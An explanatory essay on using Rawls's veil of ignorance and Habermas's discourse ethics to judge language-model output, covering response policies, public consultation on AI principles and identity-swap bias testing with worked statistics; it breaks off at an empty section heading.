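# Using Rawls's veil of ignorance and Habermas's ideal speech situation to judge AI-generated content

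## What Rawls and Habermas proposed

The veil of ignorance and the ideal speech situation are two standards of fairness from twentieth-century philosophy. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) made the veil famous in 1971 as part of a theory of social justice. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what position they would hold in it. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist who died in March 2026, developed the ideal speech situation as part of a theory of communication. In this situation, anyone can join the discussion, no one is coerced, and only the better argument counts. Both men thought that a rule is fair if people could agree to it under the right conditions.

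People now put moral and political questions to language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and write answers, statements or questions on request. Judging whether that writing is fair requires a standard. Rawls's veil of ignorance and Habermas's ideal speech situation are natural candidates because each describes a procedure rather than just one philosopher's list of correct answers. But Rawls and Habermas were writing about societies and the people who live in them, and neither explained how to judge a single piece of text.

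### Rawls: choosing without knowing one's place

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, made the social contract tradition of Locke, Rousseau and Kant more abstract. In his contract, people agree on principles of justice, rather than agreeing to enter a particular society or set up a particular government. Only afterwards do they choose a constitution and a legislature, in line with those principles. Rawls called the hypothetical situation in which they make this agreement the original position. The principles apply to what Rawls (1999), in the revised edition, calls the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, legal and economic institutions.

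The people in the original position, whom Rawls calls the parties, are equals, and each can make proposals and give reasons for them. They are rational in the economist's sense of taking effective means to their ends, and they take no interest in one another's interests. They also do not envy each other, so no one would accept a loss just so that others would have less too. Rawls did not believe real people are like this. He wanted to assume as little as possible about human goodness, so he relied on the conditions of the choice instead of on benevolence.

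Rawls's main condition is the veil of ignorance. Behind it, the parties do not know their class, social status, intelligence or strength. They also do not know their conception of the good, meaning what they think makes a life worth living, or their temperament, such as whether they dislike taking risks. Nor do they know how rich their society is, what its politics are like, or which generation they belong to.

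The parties behind the veil keep their general knowledge. They know that people in their society make conflicting claims on moderately scarce goods. They understand politics, economic theory, how societies organize themselves, and the laws of human psychology. Rawls put no limit on this kind of information, because principles have to work in real societies. If psychology shows that people living under some principle would never come to care about it, that is a reason against the principle, and the parties need to know it.

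Rawls uses taxation as one example of what the veil is for. A man who knows he is wealthy has a motive to favour a principle that condemns taxes for welfare. If he knew he was poor, he would probably argue for the opposite principle. Behind the veil he does not know whether he is rich or poor, so he has to look for a principle he could accept in either case.

The same ignorance rules out bargaining. A party cannot hold out for better terms, or form a coalition against the rest, without knowing which terms would be better. Since the parties all have the same information and reason equally well, the same arguments convince each of them. Rawls concluded that one can view the whole group's choice from the standpoint of one person selected at random. He added that anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing for principles under its restrictions. One person can therefore reason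 behind the veil alone, which most ideal assemblies do not allow.

Rawls's parties do not know what they want, so they choose principles by considering primary goods, which are things that are useful whatever else a person wants. The main ones that a society distributes are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, and income and wealth. Rawls later gives self-respect a central place too. A party can assume that more of these goods is better than less and rank principles on that basis.

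The parties choose principles from a short list of conceptions of justice, drawn mostly from the history of moral philosophy. The main rival to Rawls's own principles is utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement produces the greatest total or average well-being. Whatever the parties choose must meet some formal conditions. It must apply to everyone without naming anyone, everyone must be able to know about it, and it must rank conflicting claims and be the final authority on them.

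Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. In the final version that he gave in 1971, they come to this:

1. Each person has an equal right to the largest total system of basic liberties that everyone else can have as well.
2. Social and economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, within the limits of what each generation owes to later ones, and only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

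Rawls's list of basic liberties includes the right to vote and stand for office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience, the right to hold personal property and freedom from arbitrary arrest. He calls the requirement to benefit the least advantaged the difference principle. To illustrate it, he compares people who start life in the entrepreneurial class with those who start among unskilled workers. The entrepreneurs' better prospects are justified only if reducing them would leave the workers even worse off, perhaps because the chance of gain encourages investment and innovation that also benefit workers.

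These requirements have a strict order. Equal liberty comes first, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle, and all of them come before efficiency or total welfare. Once a society can secure the basic liberties, it may not give up any of them for prosperity, however great. It may restrict a liberty only for the sake of liberty, as when free speech in a meeting requires rules about who speaks when.

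Rawls argued that parties who care only about their own interests would still agree to terms so favourable to the worst off. They start from an equal division, since nobody behind the veil can reasonably expect more than an equal share or has any reason to accept less. But if some inequality would make everyone better off, refusing it would be shortsighted. To explain which inequalities the parties would accept, Rawls drew an analogy with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In his example, a person has to make one of three decisions (d1 to d3) without knowing which of three circumstances (c1 to c3) will occur. The table shows what the person would gain or lose in each case.

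| Decision | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 |
| d2 | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 |
| d3 | $500 | $600 | $800 |

Maximin selects d3 because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the worst outcomes of d1 and d2 are losses of $700 and $800. A person who knew the odds might well choose differently. If c3 had a probability of 0.8, and c1 and c2 had 0.1 each, the expected gain from d2 would be 0.1 × (−800) + 0.1 × 700 + 0.8 × 1,400 = $1,110, compared with $750 from d3. Someone who wanted the most money on average would then choose d2.

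Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. He thought that it becomes reasonable when three features come together, and that the original position has all three to a very high degree. One is that the chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities, and the veil ensures this. Another is that the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. Here Rawls relied on the principles themselves: they already secure a satisfactory minimum, including the equal liberties, and the parties do not want to gamble that minimum for extra wealth. The last feature is that the rejected options include outcomes a person could hardly accept. Some philosophers had held that utilitarianism could, under some conditions, justify serious violations of liberty, or even slavery or serfdom, if the benefits to others were large enough. Rawls did not need to settle whether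 that was right. With a safe alternative at hand, he thought, the parties would be unwise to take the chance. (The economist John Harsanyi had already used a very similar veil to argue for utilitarianism.)

To explain why anyone should care what imaginary people would choose, Rawls argued that people do in fact accept the conditions of the original position, or could be persuaded to by philosophical reflection. Most would agree, for instance, that nobody should be able to tailor principles to their own case. But he thought people must also compare the resulting principles with the moral judgements they are most confident in, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. If the two conflict, people need not accept whatever principles the veil produces. They can change the description of the original position, or they can decide on reflection that the judgement was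 mistaken. Repeated adjustments eventually bring principles and judgements into agreement, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium, though a new case can upset it.

### Habermas: agreement through open argument

Habermas began from speech, and in his 1981 theory of society he distinguished two ways people deal with one another. In strategic action, a person tries to influence others for personal ends. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding and coordinate what they do on the basis of reasons that each can accept or reject. A neighbour who says "please turn the music down, my daughter has an exam tomorrow" is acting communicatively. A neighbour who says "turn it down or I'll call your landlord" wants the same thing but is acting strategically. Habermas thought the strategic use of language depends on the communicative use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's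 *Jürgen Habermas* explains, a person who covertly manipulates others succeeds only because they mistakenly believe the aim is mutual understanding.

According to Habermas, anyone who speaks to reach an understanding vouches for several things at once, which he called validity claims. Fuchs (2026), in *Reason and Communication*, an essay on Habermas's legacy, lists four: understandability, truth, normative rightness and truthfulness. For example, someone who calls out to a skater, "The ice is thin," vouches that the sentence makes sense, that the ice is thin, that the warning is appropriate here, and that it is sincere. The skater can reject the warning on any of these grounds. She might not have understood the words, or she might reply that she measured the ice an hour ago, that a stranger has no business telling her where to skate, or that the speaker only wants the pond to himself.

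Accounts differ on how many validity claims a speaker makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts three, in line with Habermas's 1981 book, and leaves out understandability. The difference matters little, because a speaker meets the claim to be understandable just by uttering an understandable sentence. The claim to truth or rightness may need an argument, and only the speaker's later conduct can confirm a claim to sincerity.

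Most of the time nobody contests these claims, and people assume that the speaker could back them up. When someone does contest one, people can end the conversation, resort to pressure, or argue about the claim itself to try to restore their agreement or find a new one. Habermas reserved the word "discourse" for this last option.

Discourse has rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three levels of them. There are rules of logic and consistent usage, such as not contradicting oneself. There are rules about how to conduct an argument: participants assert only what they believe, and when someone asks them to justify an assertion, they either do so or give a reason for not doing so. And there are rules that keep power out of the discussion. For these Habermas borrowed from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

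1. Anyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No one may use coercion, internal or external, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

Habermas offered this as a sample and never drew up a complete list. A discussion that fully satisfied the rules would be an ideal speech situation, where nothing sways people except what he called the "unforced force of the better argument." He held that people who argue seriously already rely on these rules, whether or not they notice, so the rules are not a code of etiquette that a group might adopt or decline. To identify them, he looked for performative contradictions, in which the content of a statement clashes with what the speaker does in making it. The stock example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." The sentence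 could be true, but asserting that it is raining commits the speaker to believing it.

Discourse ethics, Habermas's theory of morality, applies this picture to disputes about norms, or rules for how people ought to act. Under the discourse principle, one of its two principles, a norm is valid only if everyone affected approves of it, or could approve of it, as a participant in a practical discourse. Habermas (1998) kept nearly the same wording when he asked whether a morality of equal respect and solidarity can still be justified once its religious foundation has collapsed. In his work on law and democracy, he extended the principle to all norms of action, including legal ones.

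The universalization principle is more specific about what participants must consider. In the 1983 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, everyone affected must be able to accept the consequences and side effects that would probably follow for everyone's interests if people generally observed the norm. They must also prefer those consequences to the ones expected from the known alternatives. A later version adds people's values to their interests and requires that all concerned could accept the consequences freely and jointly. Habermas compared the principle to induction in science, because it is meant to take people from their separate interests to a shared norm, much as induction takes a scientist from particular observations to a general law.

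Habermas had weightier norms in mind, but a small example may help. The residents of an apartment building want to ban noise after ten in the evening. One of them, a nurse who works nights, points out that if everyone keeps the rule, people will do their drilling at eight in the morning, when she has just gone to bed. The others now have to ask whether she too can accept this effect, and whether a rule that also sets quiet hours in the morning would be better for everyone. If they outvote her, or if she gives in because she is tired of the meeting, the building has a rule but not yet the kind of agreement Habermas was describing.

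### What separates the two procedures

Rawls makes a choice fair by keeping information from the people who choose, while Habermas makes a discussion fair by removing the barriers between speakers. These methods can require opposite things, which a word such as "impartiality" can obscure.

In the original position, the wealthy man in the welfare tax example does not know that he is wealthy, so he cannot argue for his own interests. In a discussion under Alexy's rules, he knows how wealthy he is and may say so, and a woman who depends on welfare payments may describe her situation too. The rules protect her by letting her take part, letting her question anything he asserts, and forbidding him to threaten her. He may express his dislike of paying the taxes, but that does not settle anything until he finds a reason that she could also accept. For Habermas, the discussion is partly for expressing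 the needs and attitudes that Rawls's parties must not know about.

The procedures also differ in how many people they require. Rawls imagined a referee who carries proposals between the parties and announces when they have agreed, but remarked that the referee is superfluous because the parties will all reason alike. Habermas considered other people indispensable. He criticized Kant's test of morality, in which a person asks whether everyone could act on the same maxim, because each person can carry it out alone. He quoted with approval the philosopher Thomas McCarthy's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, that the emphasis moves from what each person can will without contradiction to what all can will in agreement. On this view, I have to submit a norm to other people to find out whether it is valid, because imagining their reactions is not enough.

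The theories also differ in whether they specify principles. Rawls offers both a procedure and a result, his two principles of justice in order of priority, and he noted that a person may accept either part without the other. Habermas left the choice of norms to the participants. His discourse ethics sets out how people should settle a disagreement about a norm, but it has no counterpart to the difference principle and no ranking of liberties. A test for AI-generated content could therefore borrow Rawls's veil of ignorance or his concern for the worst off, and these would be different tests. Habermas's theory could supply only conditions on how people argue and reach agreement.

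### From a philosophical standard to an operational check

A reader cannot tell from a language model's answer whether either procedure was followed. The text does not show what anyone knew or did not know when choosing the words, and the people the answer affects have usually not discussed it. To apply the two standards, the reader has to substitute criteria that can be checked in the text.

An operational check is a test with stated inputs, steps and a result that different people can apply to a text in the same way. "Would people behind a veil of ignorance accept this answer?" is not yet such a check, because two careful readers may imagine the veil differently, reach different verdicts, and have no way to find out where their reasoning diverged. To turn the question into a check, an evaluator picks one condition of the theory and works out how the text would differ if that condition held.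 The evaluator then writes down how to look for that difference and what counts as finding it.

Two readers could check a language model's replies against the rule that participants in a discourse justify an assertion on request or give a reason for not doing so. For example, a tenant might ask a model whether her landlord may keep her deposit because of a worn carpet, get the reply that he may, and ask why. Working separately from the full transcript, the readers would mark each point where she questions an assertion and record whether the next reply gives a reason for it, explains why no reason is available, withdraws it, or does none of these. The score would be the percentage of challenges that get one of the first three responses, so four out of five would be 80 percent. If the readers disagree, they can point to the line in the transcript and see why.

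The check applies only to words, and it does not require a view on whether a language model participates in discourse. Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots give impressive communicative performances but lack full communicative competence in Habermas's sense, because that competence depends on relations to a shared world that they do not have. In Monti's terms, the share of answered challenges measures performance.

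The score also measures only a small part of what Habermas asked for. It can be high even if the tenant finds the reasons bad and the landlord, whom the answer affects as much as it affects her, is not in the conversation to question anything. It would therefore be a mistake to report 80 percent as a degree of closeness to the ideal speech situation.

The first version of a check is also unlikely to be the best one. A model could score 100 percent by answering every challenge with "because that is the law." Some readers will be sure that this isn't accountability, and can tighten the check to count only reasons the tenant could look up or test for herself. Others may decide, on reflection, that an appeal to the law alone is enough for a simple question about a carpet, and leave the check as it is. Either way, they are adjusting the check or their own judgements until the two fit, as Rawls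 did with the original position.

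## Choosing what to judge: one answer, a response policy or a process

Before writing a check, an evaluator has to decide what to apply it to. Neither Rawls nor Habermas designed his procedure for anything as small as a single answer, and an evaluator has to address their reasons before borrowing from them. A single answer is still the obvious choice, because that is what a person sees. The tenant who asked about her worn carpet got one reply, and a reader could mark it fair or unfair.

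### Rawls's restriction to the basic structure

Rawls made the basic structure the main subject of justice because its effects go deep and begin at birth. People don't choose the property law or the schools they grow up with, yet these strongly affect what they can expect from life. In *A Theory of Justice* he warned that principles for the basic structure might not work for private associations, and might have no bearing on the customs of everyday life. In 1974 he made the same point about the difference principle, calling it "a macro, not a micro principle." He thought a doctor deciding how to treat patients, or a university deciding how to treat its students, would need some other principle.

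The difference principle gives strange results when applied to something as small-scale as a reply about a carpet. Suppose the tenant is a well-paid engineer and the landlord is a widow who lives on the rent from one flat. An evaluator who marked answers by their benefit to the poorer party would have to prefer a reply that favours the landlord, whatever the law says. Rawls avoided this problem by leaving distribution to institutions. If taxes, housing law and social insurance are just, two people can settle a dispute about a deposit under the ordinary rules without asking which of them has less money.

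On a strict reading, the restriction leaves two legitimate ways to use Rawls to judge AI. The first is to keep the theory whole and apply it to the laws and institutions that govern the technology. For example, Rawls held that citizens should be able to know the principles their institutions work by, which is a reason to open a language model to public audit if a government agency uses it to decide benefit claims. The second is to use the veil alone in a new method, without claiming that Rawls's arguments support the result. Scoring a single chatbot answer by the difference principle and calling the score Rawlsian fits neither approach, because it claims Rawls's support for a use his theory doesn't cover.

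Defenders of a wider use can reply that some language models already work inside the basic structure. A model that decides who qualifies for housing benefit is part of how a state distributes income, though the same model is not when it writes a wedding toast. Scale might matter too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, points out that Claude talks with a great many people at once. If it nudged them towards its own views, the effect on society could be far larger than if one person did the same. But reach alone doesn't put something in the basic structure, since a popular cookbook can reach millions of people without settling anyone's rights or income.

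A better reply is that Rawls used the veil more widely than the difference principle. His parties also choose principles for individuals, such as a duty to help someone in need when the cost to oneself is small. Later he imagined a second original position for relations between peoples. The parties choose different principles in each case, so the veil can apply to new subjects even where the difference principle can't. But they always choose general principles, never a verdict on a single dispute.

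Rawls lifts the veil in stages once the parties have chosen their principles, and it is gone by the time anyone decides a particular case. Delegates who write a constitution learn the general facts about their society, and legislators learn more about its economy and social conditions. The judges and administrators who apply the rules to particular people may know everything about the case. This seems right for the carpet example, where a good answer depends on the country, the lease and the age of the carpet. An evaluator who ignored these facts to be impartial would be worse placed to judge the reply.

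### What Habermas's procedure tests

Habermas's discourse principle applies to norms, so it can test the norm behind a chatbot's reply but not the reply itself. If a chatbot tells a tenant that the landlord may keep the deposit, it relies on a norm, perhaps that tenants pay for any wear they cause. Tenants and landlords could discuss whether they all accept that norm, but they could not sensibly discuss every sentence in which a chatbot repeats it.

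Like Rawls, Habermas treated particular cases separately, adopting the legal theorist Klaus Günther's distinction between justifying a norm and applying it. Suppose the residents of the apartment building have agreed on their ban on late noise, and then a pipe bursts at midnight and the plumber needs a drill. The residents can decide whether the ban is appropriate in this situation without reconsidering whether it is a good rule, but they need a full description of the situation. Similarly, an evaluator judging a single answer can ask whether it applies a defensible rule sensibly, but needs a separate inquiry to determine whether the rule itself is defensible.

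The ideal speech situation is also difficult to use as a yardstick because Habermas came to reject the view that it describes a society people should try to bring about. Many readers had taken it that way after he linked it to a better form of life in the early 1970s. In his 1983 essay on discourse ethics, he explained that people who argue seriously assume that the conditions hold well enough, even when they do not. The rules of discourse are therefore unlike the rules of chess, which players have to follow for there to be a game at all. Real discussions run out of time, and participants have motives besides finding the truth, so institutions have to limit these disturbances if the discussion is to come close enough to what its participants assume. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his book on law and democracy, he treated a society integrated purely by communication as a methodological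 fiction, useful for showing how far any actual society must differ from it.

If speakers presuppose the ideal speech situation, an evaluator can use it to identify grounds for complaint. Suppose a housing association uses a language model to run an online consultation on deposits, and the residents reach agreement. Then they discover that the software had filtered out every message in Polish. They have reason to doubt their agreement, because each had assumed that anyone affected could speak. Their complaint holds regardless of how close the consultation came to perfection, but it depends on a fact about the process that nobody could find by reading the final statement.

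### From principles to response policies

The work on AI that stays closest to Rawls's use of the veil considers it as a way to choose principles for AI, not to grade outputs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) starts from Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building that theory into AI would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. Besides the veil, he considers building on values that people already share, such as human rights, and combining individual views using social choice theory.

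Gabriel expects people behind the veil to choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service and a system that works in public healthcare or welfare. They would probably want any system to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would value opportunities for human control, because they would know they had their own lives to lead. They might also object to large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On the strongest version of that principle, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values. Even reading every reply a model wrote in a day might not show whether the model met that condition.

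Principles at this level are also too general to settle what a good answer is. One principle on a list that Anthropic drew up in 2023 from a public consultation is "Choose the response that is most fair and impartial." The tenant and the landlord could endorse it and still disagree about the carpet. Gabriel notes the same problem with published codes of AI ethics, where people may agree on the word "fairness" but disagree about whether it covers outcomes as well as procedures.

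A response policy, which falls between the principle and the single answer, is how a model responds across all the times people send it much the same request. It is probably the best thing to judge with a veil-based check, because a company that trains a model to answer a common question in a certain way has in effect adopted a rule, and that rule will treat some people better than others.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine many different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices." In their example, 1,000 users ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may want to hurt someone, but most are probably curious or worried about safety. The information is easy to find and useful, so Claude can probably tell people which chemicals to keep apart and why. Claude should be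 more hesitant if the message asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making the gas, because the request is more plainly for something harmful.

Whether Claude should help with a task depends on the possible harm and benefit as well as on how many of the people asking have bad intentions. Askell and colleagues say some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could cause harm with its help. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean ill, because they could do little damage or because everyone else benefits a great deal. Thinking about the whole group also affects how Claude words a refusal. If a request is almost always innocent, Claude can decline it without implying that this particular person means harm.

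Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2026) introduces law students to the veil through a similar shift in perspective, from looking at a rule *ex post*, backwards from the present, to looking at it *ex ante*, before anyone knows how particular cases will turn out. Suppose the model advises the tenant to recover her deposit by withholding the last month's rent. She does, the landlord gives up, and *ex post* she has no complaint. But the same advice also goes to tenants whose landlords will take them to court, and *ex ante* none of them can be sure which kind of landlord they have.

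An evaluator needs more than one reply to judge a policy, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose 4 percent of a model's replies tell the tenant to stop paying rent. If 1,000 tenants ask the question, about 40 will get this bad advice. An evaluator who reads one reply has a 96 percent chance of missing it, and one who reads 50 independent replies still has about a 13 percent chance (0.96^50). The evaluator should also vary the wording of the question, because tenants will phrase it in different ways.

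The evaluator usually cannot look up the response policy. Askell and colleagues set a few absolute limits for Claude but generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, so most questions have no written rule to inspect. The evaluator instead judges a pattern in the replies.

The 1,000-users exercise differs from a veil of ignorance in ways that can change the verdict. The evaluator mainly estimates who is likely to be asking and why. Rawls's parties have no such estimate, which is one of his reasons for having them attend to the worst outcome. Someone who knows that 999 of the 1,000 senders are harmless is closer to the person in his gambling example who knows the odds and takes the larger average gain. The exercise also begins with the people who send the message. Askell and colleagues do want Claude to weigh harm to others, but an evaluator using a veil would have to count the landlord,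 who sent nothing, among the people the chooser might turn out to be.

The policy reading also becomes less useful as a conversation gets longer. Thousands of people may ask whether a landlord can keep a deposit because of a worn carpet, but far fewer will have pasted in the same lease, described the same quarrel and mentioned a hearing on Thursday. Eventually there is only one plausible sender, and the evaluator is again judging a particular case with all its facts. The evaluator can still judge a more general policy, such as asking about deadlines before giving legal advice, but has to specify how general it is.

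### Whether one person can do the judging

After choosing what to judge, an evaluator must still decide who should judge it. Habermas and Rawls debated a version of this question in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1995. Habermas objected that the veil gives all parties a common perspective from the start by removing whatever makes their perspectives differ. He proposed instead a discussion in which each person must take up the perspective of everyone else before they can ask together whether they want a norm to govern their actions.

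Habermas also thought that the veil puts too heavy a burden on the philosopher who designs it, who has to decide beforehand what the parties may know and which ideas of citizenship and cooperation to build into their situation. The results stay impartial only if those ideas still hold after whatever people later learn from experience. He also complained that the most important part of the debate is already over for citizens who live under Rawls's principles, because they can apply the founding agreement but cannot remake it.

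In his reply, Rawls denied that he was leaving the decision to a solitary thinker. He described the original position as a device for forming a conjecture about which principles are most reasonable. Citizens must then test the conjecture against their own considered judgements, and in that discussion a philosopher has no more authority than anyone else. He called this discussion, which includes all citizens, an "omnilogue."

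After this exchange, the two positions look closer than the usual contrast between monologue and dialogue suggests. Neither man thought that one person's reasoning could make a principle legitimate for everyone. But Rawls thought that a person behind the veil could arrive at a well-supported proposal before any discussion. Habermas saw any such proposal as one contribution to a discussion among the people concerned, and thought that being reached behind the veil gave it no special standing.

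An evaluator can therefore apply a veil-based check to a response policy alone, but should present the result as a conjecture. The evaluator might conclude that someone who did not know whether they were the tenant or the landlord would reject the advice to withhold rent. The tenant and the landlord should both be able to read the reasoning and dispute it, so a score of 6 out of 10 without reasons is not much use. A model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, should also give its reasoning, however reliable its scores are.

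A lone evaluator can do less with Habermas's ideal speech situation. The evaluator can establish whether tenants and landlords took part in a discussion and whether anyone stopped them from objecting, but cannot supply the agreement they might have reached. Asking a language model to play the landlord may usefully turn up objections the evaluator had overlooked, but its answers are only predictions of what a landlord would say and can't stand in for a real landlord's agreement.

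Hutan Ashrafian proposed that an AI agent write the social contract for a whole society, on the grounds that an algorithm can disregard the personal interests that people struggle to set aside. But Rawls wanted the terms of cooperation to come from an agreement among the free and equal people who live under them, and an AI agent alone cannot make that agreement for them. Ashrafian would let the population change the algorithm, but people would then need a fair procedure for deciding on the changes, and they could use that procedure to choose the contract directly.

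This objection is weaker against a model judge that checks answers about deposits. People can reasonably agree on a few standards and let a machine apply them thousands of times, as long as they can inspect and overturn the results.

Anthropic's 2023 consultation is an example of involving more people in setting the standards. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a paper on the consultation, starts from the view that developers should not be the only ones to decide how language models behave. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on those of others. Anthropic found broad agreement on most statements but also two distinct groups of opinion, and it produced 75 principles for training a model.

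The participants knew who they were, so they were not behind a veil of ignorance. They were also not in the kind of discourse Habermas described, because they could vote to agree or disagree without giving reasons that others could answer. People outside the United States did not take part, though they may also use the resulting model. The consultation still gave people outside the company a say over the standard itself, which careful grading by the company's staff could not have done.

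### Which procedure fits which object

Besides answers and policies, language models produce lists of questions, for instance for a survey or a public meeting. Such a list is more like an agenda than an answer. Even if every question is well written, the list can be unfair if it leaves out someone's concern. The veil of ignorance suits question lists fairly well, because a person who did not know which concern would be theirs would have a reason to want more than the popular ones covered. Habermas's rules are also suitable, because they let anyone introduce a topic or challenge how someone else has framed it.

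| Object | What to examine | Rawls's veil | Habermas's discourse | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | The text and the full facts of the case | Poor fit, since Rawls lifts the veil for particular cases | Limited fit: a reader can check the reasons given and whether a rule suits the case | A reader who knows the facts |
| Response policy | Many replies to the same request, in varied wordings | Good fit, though the difference principle does not come with it | Good fit if someone restates the policy as a norm and puts it to the people it affects | One evaluator can propose a verdict, which the people affected can contest |
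| Question list | The concerns on the list and those missing from it | Good fit for choosing a list without knowing which concern is one's own | Good fit if people can add questions and challenge them | An evaluator can find gaps, but the people affected know best what matters to them |
| Process | Who took part, what they could say and what pressure they faced | Fits only a process for choosing general principles | Best fit | An evaluator can check the conditions, but only the participants can reach the agreement |

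## Testing whether an answer changes with a person's identity

Someone behind the veil of ignorance would have no reason to want a language model to give one race, sex or age group better advice than another. The identity swap test applies this idea to a model's response policy. An evaluator changes only the identity of the person in a prompt and measures whether the answers change.

Economists first used the method on people. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the name, and reported in 2004 that résumés with White-sounding names got more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An evaluator can repeat the experiment on a language model thousands of times at little cost.

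### Running the test

The evaluator starts with a template with a slot for the person's identity. For the question about the worn carpet, it might read: "I have rented my flat for six years. The landlord wants to keep my £400 deposit because the living-room carpet is worn. Can he do that? Thanks, [name]." The length of the tenancy, the size of the deposit and the state of the carpet are material facts, which should affect the answer, so they stay the same in every version.

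Testing with one prompt template is not enough, because the result can depend on the kind of text the prompt asks for. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, four kinds of prompt while varying the gender and religion of the person described, and counted replies with stereotyped words. An auditor who flagged every group whose rate passed 5 percent would have flagged all the groups when the prompts asked for a story and none when they asked for a personnel memo.

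The evaluator also has to choose how the prompt indicates the person's identity. A label such as "I am a Black woman" is unambiguous, but developers may have trained the model to be careful around such labels. A name is less obvious, but it also suggests social class, and an odd result may come from that particular name rather than the group it represents. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested both labels and names, using at least two names for each group.

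The evaluator then collects several replies to each version, using a new conversation for every reply, and scores them. The simplest way is to apply a yes-or-no criterion written before anyone reads the replies, such as whether the reply explains how to dispute the deduction. The scorer should not see the name.

An evaluator who does not know what to look for can train a simple program to guess the person's identity from the reply alone. If the program does no better than chance, the replies probably don't differ systematically by identity. Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, tested models' replies to emails to university libraries from invented patrons of six racial and ethnic groups. Random guessing would be right 16.7 percent of the time. Across six models, the only statistically significant result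 for race was an accuracy of 18.6 percent.

### Telling a gap from noise

Suppose that we pair each reply to one name with a reply to another, and in 42 percent of the pairs only one reply explains how to dispute the deduction. Two replies to the same prompt might differ just as often, so this figure alone doesn't show that the name affected the answer.

Let p_A be the share of replies to version A that meet the criterion, and p_B the share for version B. If the evaluator draws one reply at random from each version, the probability that they disagree is

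D_between = p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A).

Two replies to the same version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The average of this over both versions is the noise floor:

D_within = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B).

Subtracting the noise floor leaves the disagreement that the swap adds:

D_between − D_within = (p_A − p_B)².

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator writes 20 templates and collects 10 replies to each version of each template, for a total of 200 replies per version. One swap changes the tenant's name from Emily to Lakisha, and another changes her stated age from 24 to 67. The model in this example behaves the same way on every template, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

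| Swap | Replies that explain how to dispute the deduction | Disagreement between versions | Noise floor | Gap in rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily / Lakisha | 62 of 200 / 58 of 200 | 42% | 42% | 2 points (−8 to 12) |
| Age 24 / age 67 | 180 of 200 / 120 of 200 | 42% | 33% | 30 points (21 to 39) |

The raw disagreement is the same in both rows. The disagreement between names is all noise, but the older tenant does get less help, even though her age has no bearing on who pays for a worn carpet.

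Under this formula, disagreement is insensitive to gaps between groups. A 10-point gap between two groups adds only 1 point of disagreement (0.1² = 0.01), so the evaluator should report the gap itself with an interval around it. To calculate the interval, the evaluator should treat the 20 templates as the sample, because replies to the same template tend to be similar and 200 replies therefore give less information than 200 independent observations.

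A gap of 2 points does not prove that the model treats Emily and Lakisha alike. Young and Matthews report the smallest difference that their tests would probably have detected, which they calculate as 2.80 × s/√n. A true difference of this size has an 80 percent chance of reaching significance at the usual 5 percent level. For the name swap, s is the standard deviation of the gap across templates (about 20 points) and n is the number of templates (20), which gives about 13 points. The test could therefore easily have missed a real gap of 5 points. With 80 templates, the smallest difference it would probably detect would fall to about 6 points.

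Repeating a prompt measures only how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same. Swapping a person's identity also changes the wording, and a model may react to any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they kept the gender the same and rephrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time.

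In another experiment, Yang and colleagues changed either the gender of patients or the style of their messages. In 14 of 24 comparisons, this changed the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did. But 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing the prompt. An evaluator should also test a paraphrase that alters about as many words as the change in gender or style does, because heavier rewording changes more answers.

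This stricter control can still reveal bias. Yang and colleagues showed two Qwen3 models short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the biography from a man's to a woman's cut the odds the models assigned to "professor" by about 40 percent, a clear effect even when compared with the effect of paraphrasing. But very few final answers changed, so an evaluator who counted only changed answers could have dismissed the effect. Detecting it requires the model's internal probabilities, which some companies do not release.

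### What recent audits found

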